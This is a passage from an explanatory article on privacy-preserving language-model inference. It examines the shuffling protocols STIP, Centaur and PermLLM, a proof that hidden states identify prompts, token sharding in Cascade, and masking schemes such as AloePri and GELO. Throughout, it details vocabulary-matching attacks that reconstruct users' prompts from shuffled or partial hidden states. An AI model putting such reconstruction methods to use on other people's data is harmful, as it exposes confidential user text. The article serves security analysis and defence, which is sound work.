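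Fifty tokens is a short prompt, but in small-scale tests on unshuffled states, prompts of more than 200 tokens gave nearly the same results. Thomas and colleagues also ran the attack on models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using prompts of 100 tokens. The average time ranged from 49 seconds to about five minutes and depended more on vocabulary size than on parameter count. The tests do not cover the lawyer's case, because the contract is far longer than any of these prompts and DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than any of these models. But length alone offers little protection, because the number of runs grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

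### Adding noise to the shuffle

The attack needs the attacker's run to land close to the original, so Thomas and colleagues tried to push the two apart. They tested three changes on Gemma:

- adding random noise to the embeddings;
- placing a random vector before the prompt, which alters every later hidden state through attention;
- rounding the model's weights to 8 or 4 bits.

The table gives ROUGE-L scores out of 100. Each is the highest from the six layers, since an attacker would choose the layer that reveals the most. The last column shows how well the altered model did relative to the original on LiveBench, a broad test of language, reasoning and mathematics.

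| Change | Not shuffled | Rows shuffled | Numbers within rows shuffled | Both shuffled | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Small noise | 93 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 101% |
| Noise ten times as large | 91 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6% |
| Random vector before the prompt | 93 | 17 | 19 | 19 | 103% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 89 | 86 | 75 | 73 | 98% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 88 | 84 | 83 | 71 | 92% |

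Noise without a shuffle did not protect the prompt. The score of 91 for the larger noise comes from the first layer. Scores from layer 11 onwards were below 10, but by then the noise had ruined the model. Rounding the weights did not help much in any column. The 83 in the last row is probably a copying error, because the detailed results for layers 11 to 26 give the same scores, to four decimal places, for two different shuffles. Without those repeated scores, the highest would be 75.

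The one promising result came from combining small noise with any of the shuffles, which made the reconstruction almost worthless while the model worked as well as before. Thomas and colleagues call the combination a potential way to repair STIP and Centaur, but they warn that an extended version of their attack might still succeed. The test covered only vocabulary matching and one small model. That model scored about 21 out of 100 on LiveBench even before any change, so its results are little guide to how much the noise would degrade a stronger model.

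Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) presented the attack in *Hidden No More* at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2025, describing it as effective against various shuffling and noise defences. In the May results, it worked against shuffling and noise separately, but not against small noise combined with a shuffle.

### The flaw in counting the orders

An attacker can guess the token at each position instead of the order of the numbers in its shuffled hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, so each position has only about 2¹⁷ possibilities. The designers correctly counted more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰ possible orders for the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state, but that count measures only the work of guessing the order.

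PermLLM acknowledged that someone could try every possible input, but assumed that this would take enormous computing power. That is true of guessing a whole text at once, but an attacker can guess one token at a time, which takes far less computation.

*Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, a plain-language account from Ritual, the company behind the research, explains why shuffling had looked safe. Finding the best of a huge number of separate options is usually much harder than adjusting a quantity that varies smoothly, because a near miss does not show which way to move. Vocabulary matching avoids that problem because it never searches through the possible orders.

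Counting possible orders also made larger models look safer, because a longer row has more possible orders, even though the list of candidate tokens does not grow with the row's length. Centaur's designers relied on the growing number of orders when they wrote that shuffling protects larger data more strongly.

### The flaw in the distance-correlation argument

STIP and Centaur also relied on the distance-correlation theorem, which compares a shuffled vector with a single number computed from the original using random weights. Both papers assumed that this number was safe. Thomas and colleagues raise three objections.

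Thomas and colleagues first question whether the single number is safe. Different hidden states will almost always give different single numbers, so the number might still identify the token. They derive a lower bound on the gap between two such numbers in terms of D, the sum of the absolute differences between two hidden states of 4,096 entries each. With random weights of standard deviation 1, the numbers differ by at least D/64 with a probability of at least 32%, and by at least D/32 with a probability of at least 5%.

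This objection is weaker than it looks because the bound compares two hidden states, while an attacker must pick one token out of 128,256. Thomas and colleagues point out that larger random weights would widen the gap, but those weights would also magnify any rounding error in the hidden state by the same factor. They call recovery from single numbers plausible and leave testing it to others. The designers had no evidence that the single number was safe, though nobody in this exchange has shown it to be unsafe.

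The second objection is that distance correlation does not measure whether someone can recover the data. Thomas and colleagues prove that, for any margin of error, there are two pairs of variables where the pair with the lower distance correlation allows recovery within that margin and the other does not. Their example is rather artificial. It uses a variable that is always within the margin of zero, so guessing zero always succeeds, whatever the value of the other variable.

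Suppose a table assigns a random code number to every token in a vocabulary. The codes have almost no distance correlation with the original token numbers, but anyone with the table can read a coded message immediately. An attacker with the model's weights is in a similar position, because they can use the model as the table.

Thomas and colleagues also object that the theorem covers only one vector at a time, disguised by a random linear layer. A transformer processes N vectors together, and attention makes each one depend on those before it. Vocabulary matching exploits this dependence, so no one could have predicted the attack from a bound that leaves it out. A useful guarantee would have to cover the full N by d matrix and all the steps of the model.

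This third objection seems the strongest. The theorem may well be correct, but it describes a much simpler system than the one the designers wanted to protect.

### Which party could read the prompt

Thomas and colleagues conclude that all three protocols are insecure. Their attack could reveal the user's prompt to the cloud company in STIP and Centaur, where the company receives the shuffled values. In PermLLM, the user receives them, so the attack does not reveal the prompt to the model's provider. The paper's conclusion covers any party that receives these values, so it would matter for PermLLM if someone changed the protocol to have a server compute the nonlinear steps. PermLLM shuffles the values to protect the provider's weights, and recovering prompts does not test how well that works.

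In STIP and Centaur, the developer withholds the original weights from the cloud, but the attack can use the shuffled weights the cloud holds. These give correct results on inputs shuffled in the same way, so the cloud can run texts of its choosing through the shuffled model and compare the results with what it receives.

Thomas and colleagues argue that the cloud lacks only the embedding table, and that this would delay it at most. In many model families, the model's last matrix contains the same numbers as the embedding table, and the cloud has that matrix in shuffled form. In other models, the cloud could collect embeddings from many users' requests over time. The argument requires that embeddings stay distinct after sorting, which they checked for Gemma, Llama and Mistral models.

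They did not run the attack on any of the three protocols. Their tests used shuffled hidden states taken directly from Gemma and Llama, and the step from there to STIP and Centaur is an argument. For STIP it is a short one. STIP's cloud holds the hidden states after every layer, with the rows in their true order and a single column order for all of them, which is a weaker disguise than the ones in the tests. Centaur's cloud sees the inputs to the nonlinear steps instead, and these include attention scores, which the tests did not cover. (One sentence in the attack paper names Centaur's developer as the party that sees the shuffled values, but Centaur's own description sends them to the cloud.)

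The results also don't carry over to models such as BERT, which many of Centaur's tests used. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so the first word's hidden state depends on every later word, and an attacker cannot work out the words one by one.

### The shuffle that nobody broke

All the shuffles tested keep the numbers of each row together. Before GELU, a party can instead shuffle all N × d numbers of the matrix. An attacker would then see the numbers but not know which belong to the same position. Thomas and colleagues write that they have not demonstrated a successful attack on this kind of shuffle.

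None of the three protocols relies on the stronger shuffle alone. PermLLM also reveals the inputs to softmax and layer normalisation, under the weaker shuffle. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might reveal only the inputs to functions such as GELU. It would have to compute softmax, the slowest of the nonlinear steps, under cryptography, so it would lose most of the speed that made shuffling attractive.

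### What the designers published afterwards

The final version of the Centaur paper appeared in the ACL conference proceedings in July 2025, two months after the attack. The abstract still describes Centaur as resisting "diverse data reconstruction attacks". Luo and colleagues tested three attacks, none of which was vocabulary matching, and do not cite Thomas and colleagues.

Those tests had seemed reassuring because the attacks did no better on Centaur's shuffled values than on random numbers. Luo and colleagues describe two of the three attacks as adjusting a trial input until its intermediate values match the observed ones. Shuffling puts nearly every observed number in the wrong position for this comparison, so these attacks fail even if the numbers themselves identify the text. The low scores reflect a limit of the attacks and are weak evidence of how much the shuffled values reveal.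 Luo and colleagues ask other language researchers to evaluate such attack analyses.

STIP appeared at NDSS in February 2026, nine months after the attack, and does not cite Thomas and colleagues. In it, Yuan and colleagues repeat both earlier arguments and conclude that inferring the original inputs is infeasible. Their attack experiments all target the weights, for example by trying to fine-tune the shuffled model back into a working one. For the users' text, they report only distance correlations.

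Their proposal to change the secret orders regularly helps against a cloud that has learned one order and could reuse it on later prompts, but not against vocabulary matching, which does not need the order. In the strongest test by Thomas and colleagues, every row already had its own order.

The trusted hardware in the 2026 version changes the situation more, because the embedding lookup now happens inside it. Yuan and colleagues do not test whether this would hinder an attacker trying to recover the prompt. In the three-month commercial deployment, they kept ten differently shuffled copies of the model.

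The omissions may be a matter of timing, particularly for Centaur, because conference papers are often nearly final months before publication. Still, a company that chose either protocol based on its published paper would find no warning there. Thomas and colleagues moved on to a different design, Cascade, which gives each party only some of the rows.

### A proof that hidden states identify the prompt

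Vocabulary matching works only if different texts have different hidden states. In May 2025 the evidence for this was experimental, but in October Nikolaou and colleagues proved that it is true for nearly all possible settings of a model's weights.

When two different prompts run through the same model, the difference between their final hidden states is a function of the model's weights. Every step of the model, from the matrix products to softmax and GELU, is smooth in a strict mathematical sense called real-analytic, so this function is too. Like a polynomial, a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has probability zero of landing in it. For instance, x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a random real number between −10 and 10 has probability zero of being either.

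It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one for every pair. For prompts that differ in their last token, they choose weights that pass the last embedding straight through the model. For prompts that differ only earlier, they make one part of the attention step attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ, so that the token there determines the output. Since such a setting always exists, a model that starts from random weights gives the two prompts different hidden states with probability one.

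Training then changes the weights and could conceivably move them into the thin set. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step of gradient descent, the basic training method, can stretch or bend the space of possible weights but cannot flatten a region with volume into a thin set. The same holds after any finite number of steps, and when each step uses only a batch of the data. Because a model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are finitely many prompts, and the result covers all pairs of them at once.

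The theorem is stronger than vocabulary matching requires. It states that the last position's hidden state is by itself different for every prompt, so in principle that one vector determines the entire text.

### Looking for collisions

A proof about idealised models does not show how far apart the hidden states are in real ones. Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, general web text, a mixed public collection and Python code. For each of six models, they compared the last hidden states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as the same if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no such pair.

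| Model | Smallest distance after the first layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

Even the closest pair was a thousand times further apart than the limit. The distances grow with depth, whereas people had hoped that deep layers would blur the text.

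Random prompts might be too different from each other to collide, so Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a harder test. They took the ten prompts whose hidden states lay closest to those of other prompts and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma3-1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs of prompts that differed only in their last token. They again found no collisions in either Gemma3-1B or GPT-2 Small.

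Given hidden states from GPT-2 Small, a program recovered the exact text of all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long. Ten of the prompts were random tokens, so recovery does not depend on the text being predictable. This matters for account numbers and passwords, which a language model could not guess from context.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof treats weights and hidden states as real numbers with unlimited precision. Processors round them to a limited number of digits, so two prompts could in principle produce the same rounded state. Nikolaou and colleagues list rounding weights among the deliberate choices that could cause such collisions, but they found none in three models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits. They write that rounding more than doubled the smallest distances between states. In their figures, this is true of all three models at 8 bits, but only of Phi-4-mini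 at 4 bits. In the other two, 4-bit rounding increased the distances by 50% to 80%. The program still recovered all 50 ten-token test prompts on 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that the recovery succeeds as long as the error in each hidden state is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates for that position. A defender might therefore add noise, because noise larger than that margin can make a wrong candidate look closer than the right one.

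The training result, as stated, covers plain gradient descent, but developers usually train large models with variants that adjust the step for each weight. The collision tests suggest that this makes no difference in practice. A developer could also create collisions on purpose, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding. Prompts that differ only in those two tokens would then be indistinguishable.

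Two other limits matter more for judging a protocol. The recovery program needs the hidden states of every position at some layer. The last row alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovering the prompt from that row to future work. The theorem also covers only hidden states whose numbers are in their true order. It does not rule out two prompts having the same numbers in different orders, so the evidence that shuffled states identify the text still comes from the May experiments.

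Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue from their results that any system that stores or transmits them should meet the same data-protection obligations as one that handles the text itself. They contrast this with the position of Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who argued in 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data because training turns the data into abstract mathematical representations. That position is about training data and leaves open the status of hidden states computed from a user's prompt. A lawyer who sent a contract through STIP would be giving the cloud company shuffled hidden states, which the legal argument does not specifically cover. But Thomas and colleagues recovered at least 97.6% of their prompts from them, so it would be unwise to treat shuffled states as anonymous.

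## Giving each party only some positions of the prompt, 2025

Vocabulary matching takes little compute because the attacker has a hidden state for every position and can recover one token at a time. An attacker who is missing some of the hidden states has to guess several tokens at once, and each additional token multiplies the work. In July 2025, two months after publishing the attack, Thomas and colleagues proposed Cascade, a protocol that relies on this difficulty. Cascade uses no cryptography and doesn't shuffle or mask the hidden states. Its only protection is token sharding, which gives each machine the hidden states for only some positions and is meant to leave no machine with enough of them to rebuild the text.

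### One layer on two kinds of machine

Cascade has computing nodes, which hold rows of the hidden-state matrix, and attention nodes, which work out how one group of rows affects another. A layer takes four steps:

1. Each computing node normalises its own rows and computes their queries, keys and values.
2. It sends these to the attention nodes. Each attention node gets the queries of one group of positions, and the keys and values of the same group or another one.
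3. The attention node computes the scores for its queries and keys, applies softmax to them, and adds up its values with the resulting weights. It returns this partial result to the computing nodes, together with the largest score in each row and the sum of the row's exponentials.
4. Each computing node merges the partial results for its rows and runs the feed-forward step. It now holds the same rows of the next layer's matrix.

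Attention compares every query with every key, so there must be an attention node for each pairing of one group's queries with one group's keys. Eight groups need 64 attention nodes.

Softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials across the whole row, but each attention node has only part of each row, so the merging has to correct for this. For the earlier scores 2, 0 and 1, softmax gives 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If one attention node has the first two scores and another has the third, the first node gets weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and its exponentials add up to 8.39. The second has a single score, so its weight is 1 and its sum is 2.72. The two sums add up to 11.11, so the computing node gives the first partial result a share of 8.39/11.11, or 0.755, and the second a share of 0.245. Multiplying the nodes' weights by these shares gives 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 again.

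In general, if attention node k returns the partial result uₖ and the sum wₖ, the merged output is Σwₖuₖ / Σwₖ. Each node subtracts its largest score before taking exponentials, as ordinary software does, and sends that score to the computing node, which corrects for it. Apart from rounding, the merged output is the same as the ordinary model's, so Cascade needs no approximations or retraining. On a single machine, Cascade's steps increased BERT-Base's running time from 91 to 109 milliseconds.

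After the last layer, the computing node that holds the final position computes the scores for the next token and picks a token. It sends that token's embedding to the node that will hold the next position, and the process repeats.

### What each node sees

| | At every layer | At the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing node | The true hidden states of its own positions, and the partial results, largest scores and sums that the attention nodes return for them | The plain tokens at its positions |
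| Attention node | The queries of one group of positions, and the keys and values of one group | In the worst case, enough to work out the tokens of both groups |

The computing nodes see plain tokens because they receive embeddings, as the first server in Petals does. They also know where their tokens belong in the text because they add the position information themselves. Thomas and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody should use Cascade when every token has to stay secret.

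The answer is exposed in the same way as the prompt. Each new token is visible to the node that picks it and to the node that receives its embedding, so a computing node can read at least as large a fraction of the answer as of the prompt.

### Which positions go to which node

Cascade's privacy depends on which rows a node holds as well as how many. Thomas and colleagues concentrate on layouts in which each computing node gets short clusters of neighbouring positions at regular intervals. Their example has clusters of two positions every six, in a text of ten tokens. The question about Spain's most populated city happens to have ten tokens without its start and end markers, so the layout would divide it like this:

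| Computing node | Positions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | What is … city in |
| 2 | 3, 4, 9, 10 | currently the … Spain ? |
| 3 | 5, 6 | most populated |

Node 1 receives "What is" directly. From the second layer on, it also has a hidden state for position 7, which depends on all seven tokens up to that point. In principle, it could run the model on every possible filling of the gap until one reproduced that state. Thomas and colleagues count the gap as five tokens in their plain-language account. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 entries, there are 256,000⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible fillings. At a billion runs a second, far faster than any real machine, trying them all would take over 30 billion years.

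That estimate is too high because it treats the token at position 7 as unknown, although node 1 read it at the first layer. Only positions 3 to 6 are unknown, which leaves about 4 × 10²¹ runs. These would take some 136,000 years at the same speed, so the search is still infeasible. The formal theorem in the Cascade paper uses this stricter way of counting gaps.

The longest gap between rows determines how much computation this method needs. Someone with rows 1, 3, 6 and 8 of a ten-token text would have to guess groups of one, two, three and two tokens in turn, and nearly all the computation would go into the group of three. The method could not recover the last two tokens, because none of the four rows depends on them.

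Thomas and colleagues define a threshold, the smallest number of consecutive unknown tokens that an attacker cannot feasibly search, and put it at three or less for typical vocabularies. Three unknown tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 make 10¹⁵ combinations. Ruling out unlikely words leaves an attacker fewer combinations to try, but the number still grows exponentially with the length of the gap, so Thomas and colleagues recommend wider gaps. They treat this extended version of vocabulary matching as a theoretical threat, and assume in the attacker's favour that different ways of filling the gap almost never give the same hidden state.

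### The partial results

A computing node also receives partial attention results, which complicate the argument. At the first layer, the partial result from one group depends only on that group's tokens and the node's own tokens, which the node already knows, so it involves fewer unknown tokens than a hidden state from deeper in the model. Thomas and colleagues prove that blocking vocabulary matching on these results requires the gaps between a node's clusters to be at least as long as the threshold.

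The theorem gives a necessary condition. Thomas and colleagues argue in an appendix that wide gaps and large clusters are also sufficient at the first layer. To recover the missing tokens there, a node would have to choose one vector from each of several lists, each as long as the vocabulary, so that the vectors add up to a known total. This is related to the subset-sum problem, which has no known method that is fast in all cases. They think solving it is probably infeasible once clusters have eight positions. They raise the figure to nine because the node also sees the largest scores, which might reveal one token per group.

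This argument is much weaker than the simulation proofs behind secret sharing. It assumes that what a node can guess about one group of words tells it nothing about another group, but words in a sentence depend on each other. Thomas and colleagues admit that the assumption may fail in practice. A problem that is hard in its worst cases can also be easy in typical ones. The argument covers only the first layer, and only layouts in which the attention nodes' groups follow the same clusters as the computing nodes.

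### Filling the gaps from context

Someone reading "What is … city in" would guess the missing text rather than search 10²¹ combinations. Language models are good at such guessing, so Thomas and colleagues ran two experiments on how well a trained model fills the gaps.

In one test, the attacker had only the plain tokens of a single computing node and used ModernBERT-large, a model trained to restore missing words, to fill in the rest of 200 texts from educational web pages. The ROUGE-L score was below 10 out of 100 when there were eight or more computing nodes and clusters of eight or more positions.

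The other experiment gave the attacker hidden states from after the first layer. Thomas and colleagues trained a version of Gemma-2-2B-IT, with attention running in both directions, to reconstruct the whole text from one node's rows, given the layout. The table gives ROUGE-L scores out of 100, where lower means better privacy.

| Positions per cluster | 4 computing nodes | 8 computing nodes | 12 computing nodes |
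|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.1 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| 4 | 42.7 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
| 8 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 19.1 |

BLEU, a second measure of overlap, fell similarly, from 54 to 8. With 24 computing nodes and clusters of eight, ROUGE-L fell to 14.4. Rows from layers 11 and 21 revealed about as much as rows from layer 1. A larger attacking model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did no better. It scored 17.2 when reconstructing text from its own hidden states with eight nodes and clusters of eight, compared with 22.2 for Gemma.

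Attention nodes are harder to protect because each one handles two groups and so sees twice as many positions as a computing node. Thomas and colleagues therefore split each computing node's positions again, assigning them in turn to several smaller groups. With eight computing nodes and clusters of eight, the attacker scored 30.6 against an attention node after a two-way split, 26.4 after a three-way split and 23.8 after a four-way split, compared with 22.2 against a computing node. Thomas and colleagues recommend splitting at least four ways.

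These scores average over all the words in a text, which is the wrong measure for a confidential document. Longer clusters make the gaps harder to fill, but they also give each node longer passages to read directly. If the lawyer's contract had 4,096 tokens, each of eight computing nodes would get 512 of them, as 64 passages of eight consecutive tokens. Eight tokens can hold a client's name or the price, but ROUGE-L would count such a passage as only a small fraction of the text.

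Thomas and colleagues ran all these tests themselves, though as the inventors of vocabulary matching they know that attack better than anyone.

They also suggest hiding the plain tokens by running the first few layers under secret sharing and then switching to Cascade. Each party would send every computing node its shares of that node's rows, and the node would add them up. No node would receive an embedding, but the first layers would carry the full overhead of cryptography. Thomas and colleagues did not time the combination, and they leave open how many layers it would need.

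### How many operators must stay apart

Nodes that pool their views get every position that any of them holds. In the ten-token example, nodes 1 and 3 together have "What is … most populated city in", which a reader can complete without any computation. Pooling also shrinks the gap in the middle from four tokens to two, below the threshold of three. In a longer text with more nodes, a few colluding nodes would gain less, and the number needed to recover the prompt depends on the layout. Thomas and colleagues conclude that Cascade generally needs many nodes that do not collude.

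The recommended settings make that number very large. Eight computing nodes with a four-way split give 32 groups, and so 1,024 attention nodes. Some of these see the same positions. For example, a node with the queries of group 5 and the keys of group 9 learns about the same tokens as one with the queries of group 9 and the keys of group 5, so one operator could run both. That still leaves more than 500 different combinations of positions, and a user would have to trust that their operators are not sharing what they see.

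In PUMA, a single server learns nothing, but any two that collude can recover the whole prompt. In Cascade, each computing node learns part of the text on its own, and the protection weakens gradually as more nodes collude.

### Speed, and the settings behind it

Cascade's great advantage is its speed. The table shows one pass of a 128-token prompt through two small models.

| Protocol | BERT-Base, time | BERT-Base, traffic | BERT-Large, time | BERT-Large, traffic |
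|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPCFormer | 55.3 s | 12.1 GB | 141.2 s | 32.6 GB |
| PUMA | 33.9 s | 10.8 GB | 73.7 s | 27.2 GB |
| Cascade, 4 computing nodes on 6 machines | 0.59 s | 0.04 GB | 1.57 s | 0.10 GB |
| Cascade, 8 computing nodes on 18 machines | 0.74 s | 0.08 GB | 1.58 s | 0.20 GB |
| Ordinary inference | 0.09 s | None | 0.27 s | None |

The machines had ordinary processors instead of graphics cards and were all in one region, with a 2 Gb/s connection and a delay of 0.38 milliseconds. The plain-language account describes this as a wide-area network, a term that usually means a much slower network. Much of the remaining slowdown came from Ray, the general-purpose software that connected the machines. With a single computing node, using Ray roughly tripled the time.

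PUMA's figures come from its own paper, so they were measured on different hardware. PUMA also hides the model's weights, which Cascade does not. Thomas and colleagues changed MPCFormer to use public weights so that its comparison with Cascade would be fairer. The differences in hardware and weight privacy are far from enough to explain a 45-fold gap.

The larger problem is that Thomas and colleagues did not time the settings they recommend. The runs in the table used clusters of a single position and did not split the attention groups. In the privacy tests, a computing node in that layout gave a reconstruction score of 70.1 with four nodes and 46.7 with eight. According to their formula, traffic grows in proportion to the number of groups, so a four-way split would raise it fourfold, to about 0.3 gigabytes for BERT-Base with eight computing nodes. That is still about a 35th of PUMA's traffic.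 Longer clusters add no traffic under the formula, but a run with 1,024 attention nodes might have delays that the formula leaves out. They hope to test larger numbers of nodes in future.

Even in the 18-machine run, each machine hosted about four of the 72 nodes (eight computing nodes and 64 attention nodes). That is reasonable for measuring speed, but nodes on the same machine could pool their views.

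The tests on larger models went further in this direction. They used only two computing nodes and no splitting:

| Model | Parameters | Time for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1 billion | 2.7 s |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 12.7 s |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | 22.7 s |

With two groups, one attention node gets the queries of one half of the text and the keys of the other half, so at the first layer it has information about every token in the prompt. These runs show that the method scales to bigger models, with time growing more slowly than model size, but the timings are for a configuration that does not protect the prompt. Thomas and colleagues compare the 12.7 seconds with PUMA's time on Llama-2-7B, which they give as about 300 seconds in their paper and 55 minutes in the plain-language account. The 300-second figure matches PUMA's published results for very short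 prompts, so it probably understates Cascade's speed advantage.

Distance would slow Cascade more than these tests suggest, because operators independent enough to be trusted not to collude are unlikely to keep all their machines in one building. Each layer needs two trips across the network, one to the attention nodes and one back. For a 32-layer model such as Llama-2-7B, that adds about 0.02 seconds per token between machines in the same region. With a delay of 60 milliseconds per trip, as between two distant companies, it adds 3.8 seconds per token, or more than six minutes for a 100-token answer.

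Each computing node also needs its own copy of nearly all the weights, because every row passes through the same matrices. For the lawyer's DeepSeek-R1, eight computing nodes would need eight copies, each on about 32 H100 processors. At the price Pal gives, this hardware would cost over $6 million, not counting the attention nodes. Many users could share it, as they do with any hosted model, so the cost per question might be modest. But needing a copy on each node prevents small operators from pooling their hardware to run a model too big for any one of them, as Petals allows.

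### Other ways to spread a prompt

Other researchers were also distributing private inference in 2025. Cunningham cites one such design, Fission, by Ugurbil and colleagues, as related work.

*Federated Attention* (November 2025) addresses a different situation, in which several participants each have a private prompt and want one answer that draws on all of them, without showing one another the text. For example, two law firms on the same side of a case might each hold a confidential file and want a joint summary. The paper presents the method as the counterpart of federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. The method is meant for networks of small devices with little computing power and limited bandwidth, and the paper reports that it works well under those constraints.

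Cascade gives fragments of one user's text to machines belonging to strangers. In Federated Attention, each participant already knows its own part of the prompt, but it may learn about the others' parts from what they exchange and from the answer itself. Good performance on a slow network does not show how much it can learn. A joint summary useful to both firms will reveal to each something about the other's file.

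## Secret masks, and the 2026 attacks on shuffling and masking

Cascade and STIP both let some party see actual values from inside the model. Cascade limits how many token positions each party holds, and STIP puts the values in a secret order. In 2026, several teams changed the values themselves by applying a secret mask to the hidden states before an untrusted server sees them. Whoever holds the mask then removes it from the server's result.

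Suppose the hidden state for "contract" is (2, 0, 1) and the weight matrix has the rows (1, 3), (5, 2) and (4, −1). The true product is (6, 5). The mask holder draws random numbers (1, 4, −2) and adds them to the hidden state, so the server receives (3, 4, −1). Sorting no longer helps the server, because these numbers don't match any word in the vocabulary. The server multiplies them by the weights and returns (19, 18). Multiplying the mask alone by the weights gives (13, 13), and subtracting that from the server's result leaves (6, 5).

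The subtraction works because matrix multiplication is linear, so multiplying a sum gives the sum of the separate products. Softmax, GELU and layer normalisation are not linear, so subtraction cannot remove the mask from their outputs. A design therefore has to use a mask that can still be removed after these functions, or compute them where the server cannot see the data.

Secret sharing also hides values under random numbers, and it hides them perfectly. The 2026 designs give up some of that protection for speed by calculating with ordinary decimal numbers, limiting the size of the mask or reusing part of the secret. The proof for secret sharing doesn't cover any of these changes.

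### AloePri: a secret vocabulary and a transformed model

AloePri, introduced in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), changes the prompt and the weights together so that the two changes cancel, a technique called covariant obfuscation. It suits a client, such as the lawyer, that can download an open-weight model and process its files but cannot afford to run it.

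1. The client draws a secret permutation of the vocabulary, which gives every token a substitute. "Contract" might become "banana" in every prompt.
2. The client reorders the embedding table and the model's last matrix to match, so the model treats "banana" as "contract".
3. The server could uncover the substitutes by comparing the new tables with the public ones. To prevent this, the client adds random noise to both tables and multiplies the weight matrices by secret key matrices. Each key matrix cancels against an inverse in the next part of the model.
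4. The client uploads the transformed model. For each prompt, it swaps the tokens, sends the result as text, and translates the answer back.

The server sees the prompt and the answer in substitute tokens, the transformed weights, and a transformed hidden state for every position at every layer. It runs its usual software, so AloePri hardly slows it down. On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters like the lawyer's model, a token took 19.6 milliseconds instead of 19.1. The client took about eight hours to transform the weights. The server must store a separate copy of the model for each client, because each client has its own secrets.

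Lin and colleagues tried seven attacks. The most successful was a version of vocabulary matching that compares the original weights with the transformed ones to uncover the substitutes. The table shows its results on prompts that contain personal details.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens recovered | Personal details recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 8 billion | 2.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 671 billion | 4.8% | 1.1% |
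| Qwen3-MoE | 30 billion | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 14 billion | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 19.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 25.1% | 1.6% |

The paper's abstract gives the share for DeepSeek, "less than 5%", but it was about five times as high for one of the Qwen models. Personal details were safer than tokens in general, perhaps because an attacker has to recover every token of a name to read it.

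On Qwen2.5-14B, three attacks on hidden states recovered nothing, including the search that Dong, Meng and colleagues had used on layer-split models. A further experiment tested that search against parts of the design. With only the noise in place, it recovered 40% of the tokens from hidden states and 87% from attention scores. Adding the key matrices cut recovery from hidden states to 0.8% but left recovery from attention scores at 87%. Recovery from attention scores fell to zero only when the client also shuffled the attention heads and blocks of numbers within them, so AloePri still depends on shuffling to protect those scores.

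The noise reduces accuracy somewhat. DeepSeek lost at most 2.9 points on five standard tests and gained slightly on one. Losses were larger elsewhere, and Qwen3-MoE fell from 89.6 to 82.2 on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Halving the noise on the embedding table let the weight-matching attack recover over 30% of the tokens from Qwen2.5-14B.

AloePri also comes with a theorem, but it covers a version with an optional extra step, in which the client replaces some tokens at random before applying the secret vocabulary. The theorem shows that this combination leaks less than random replacement alone, by a measure related to differential privacy, but not that the leak is small. Where the replacement protects little, the bound grows in proportion to the size of the vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 entries. Lin and colleagues say they aim for "adjustable security for constrained attackers"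 rather than protection against the strongest possible attacker.

### Keeping the mask in trusted hardware

GELO, Talaria and SpliTEE keep the mask in a trusted execution environment, the kind of isolated hardware that the 2026 version of STIP uses. This hardware can send a remote user signed proof of the code it is running. The environment holds the prompt and computes the nonlinear steps, while an ordinary graphics processor, whose memory the operator can read, does the large matrix multiplications on masked values.

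A model that runs entirely inside such an environment needs no mask, and the large cloud companies already rent out suitable machines. The three teams split the work because trusted environments have limited capacity. Many run on ordinary processors, which are slow for language models. Confidential graphics processors are faster, but a data centre may have only a few. Giving each client a private copy of the model also takes a lot of memory.

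With these designs, the user has to trust a chip maker instead of two companies that promise not to collude. All three designs assume that the operator follows the protocol, and none of them covers side channels, such as the timing of operations inside the environment.

### GELO: blending the rows

*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) masks hidden states by mixing positions together. Suppose a batch contains the hidden states (2, 0, 1) for "contract" and (3, 1, 1) for "price". The environment might send the server the first plus twice the second, which is (8, 2, 3), and the sum of the two, which is (5, 1, 2). The server multiplies both mixtures by the weights. The environment then undoes the mixing and gets exactly the results that the original hidden states would have given.

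In general, the environment draws a secret invertible matrix A for a batch H of n rows and sends U = AH. The server returns UW, and the environment recovers HW by computing A⁻¹UW. The environment draws a new A for every batch and combines requests from several users. It also runs the first few layers and the last one itself.

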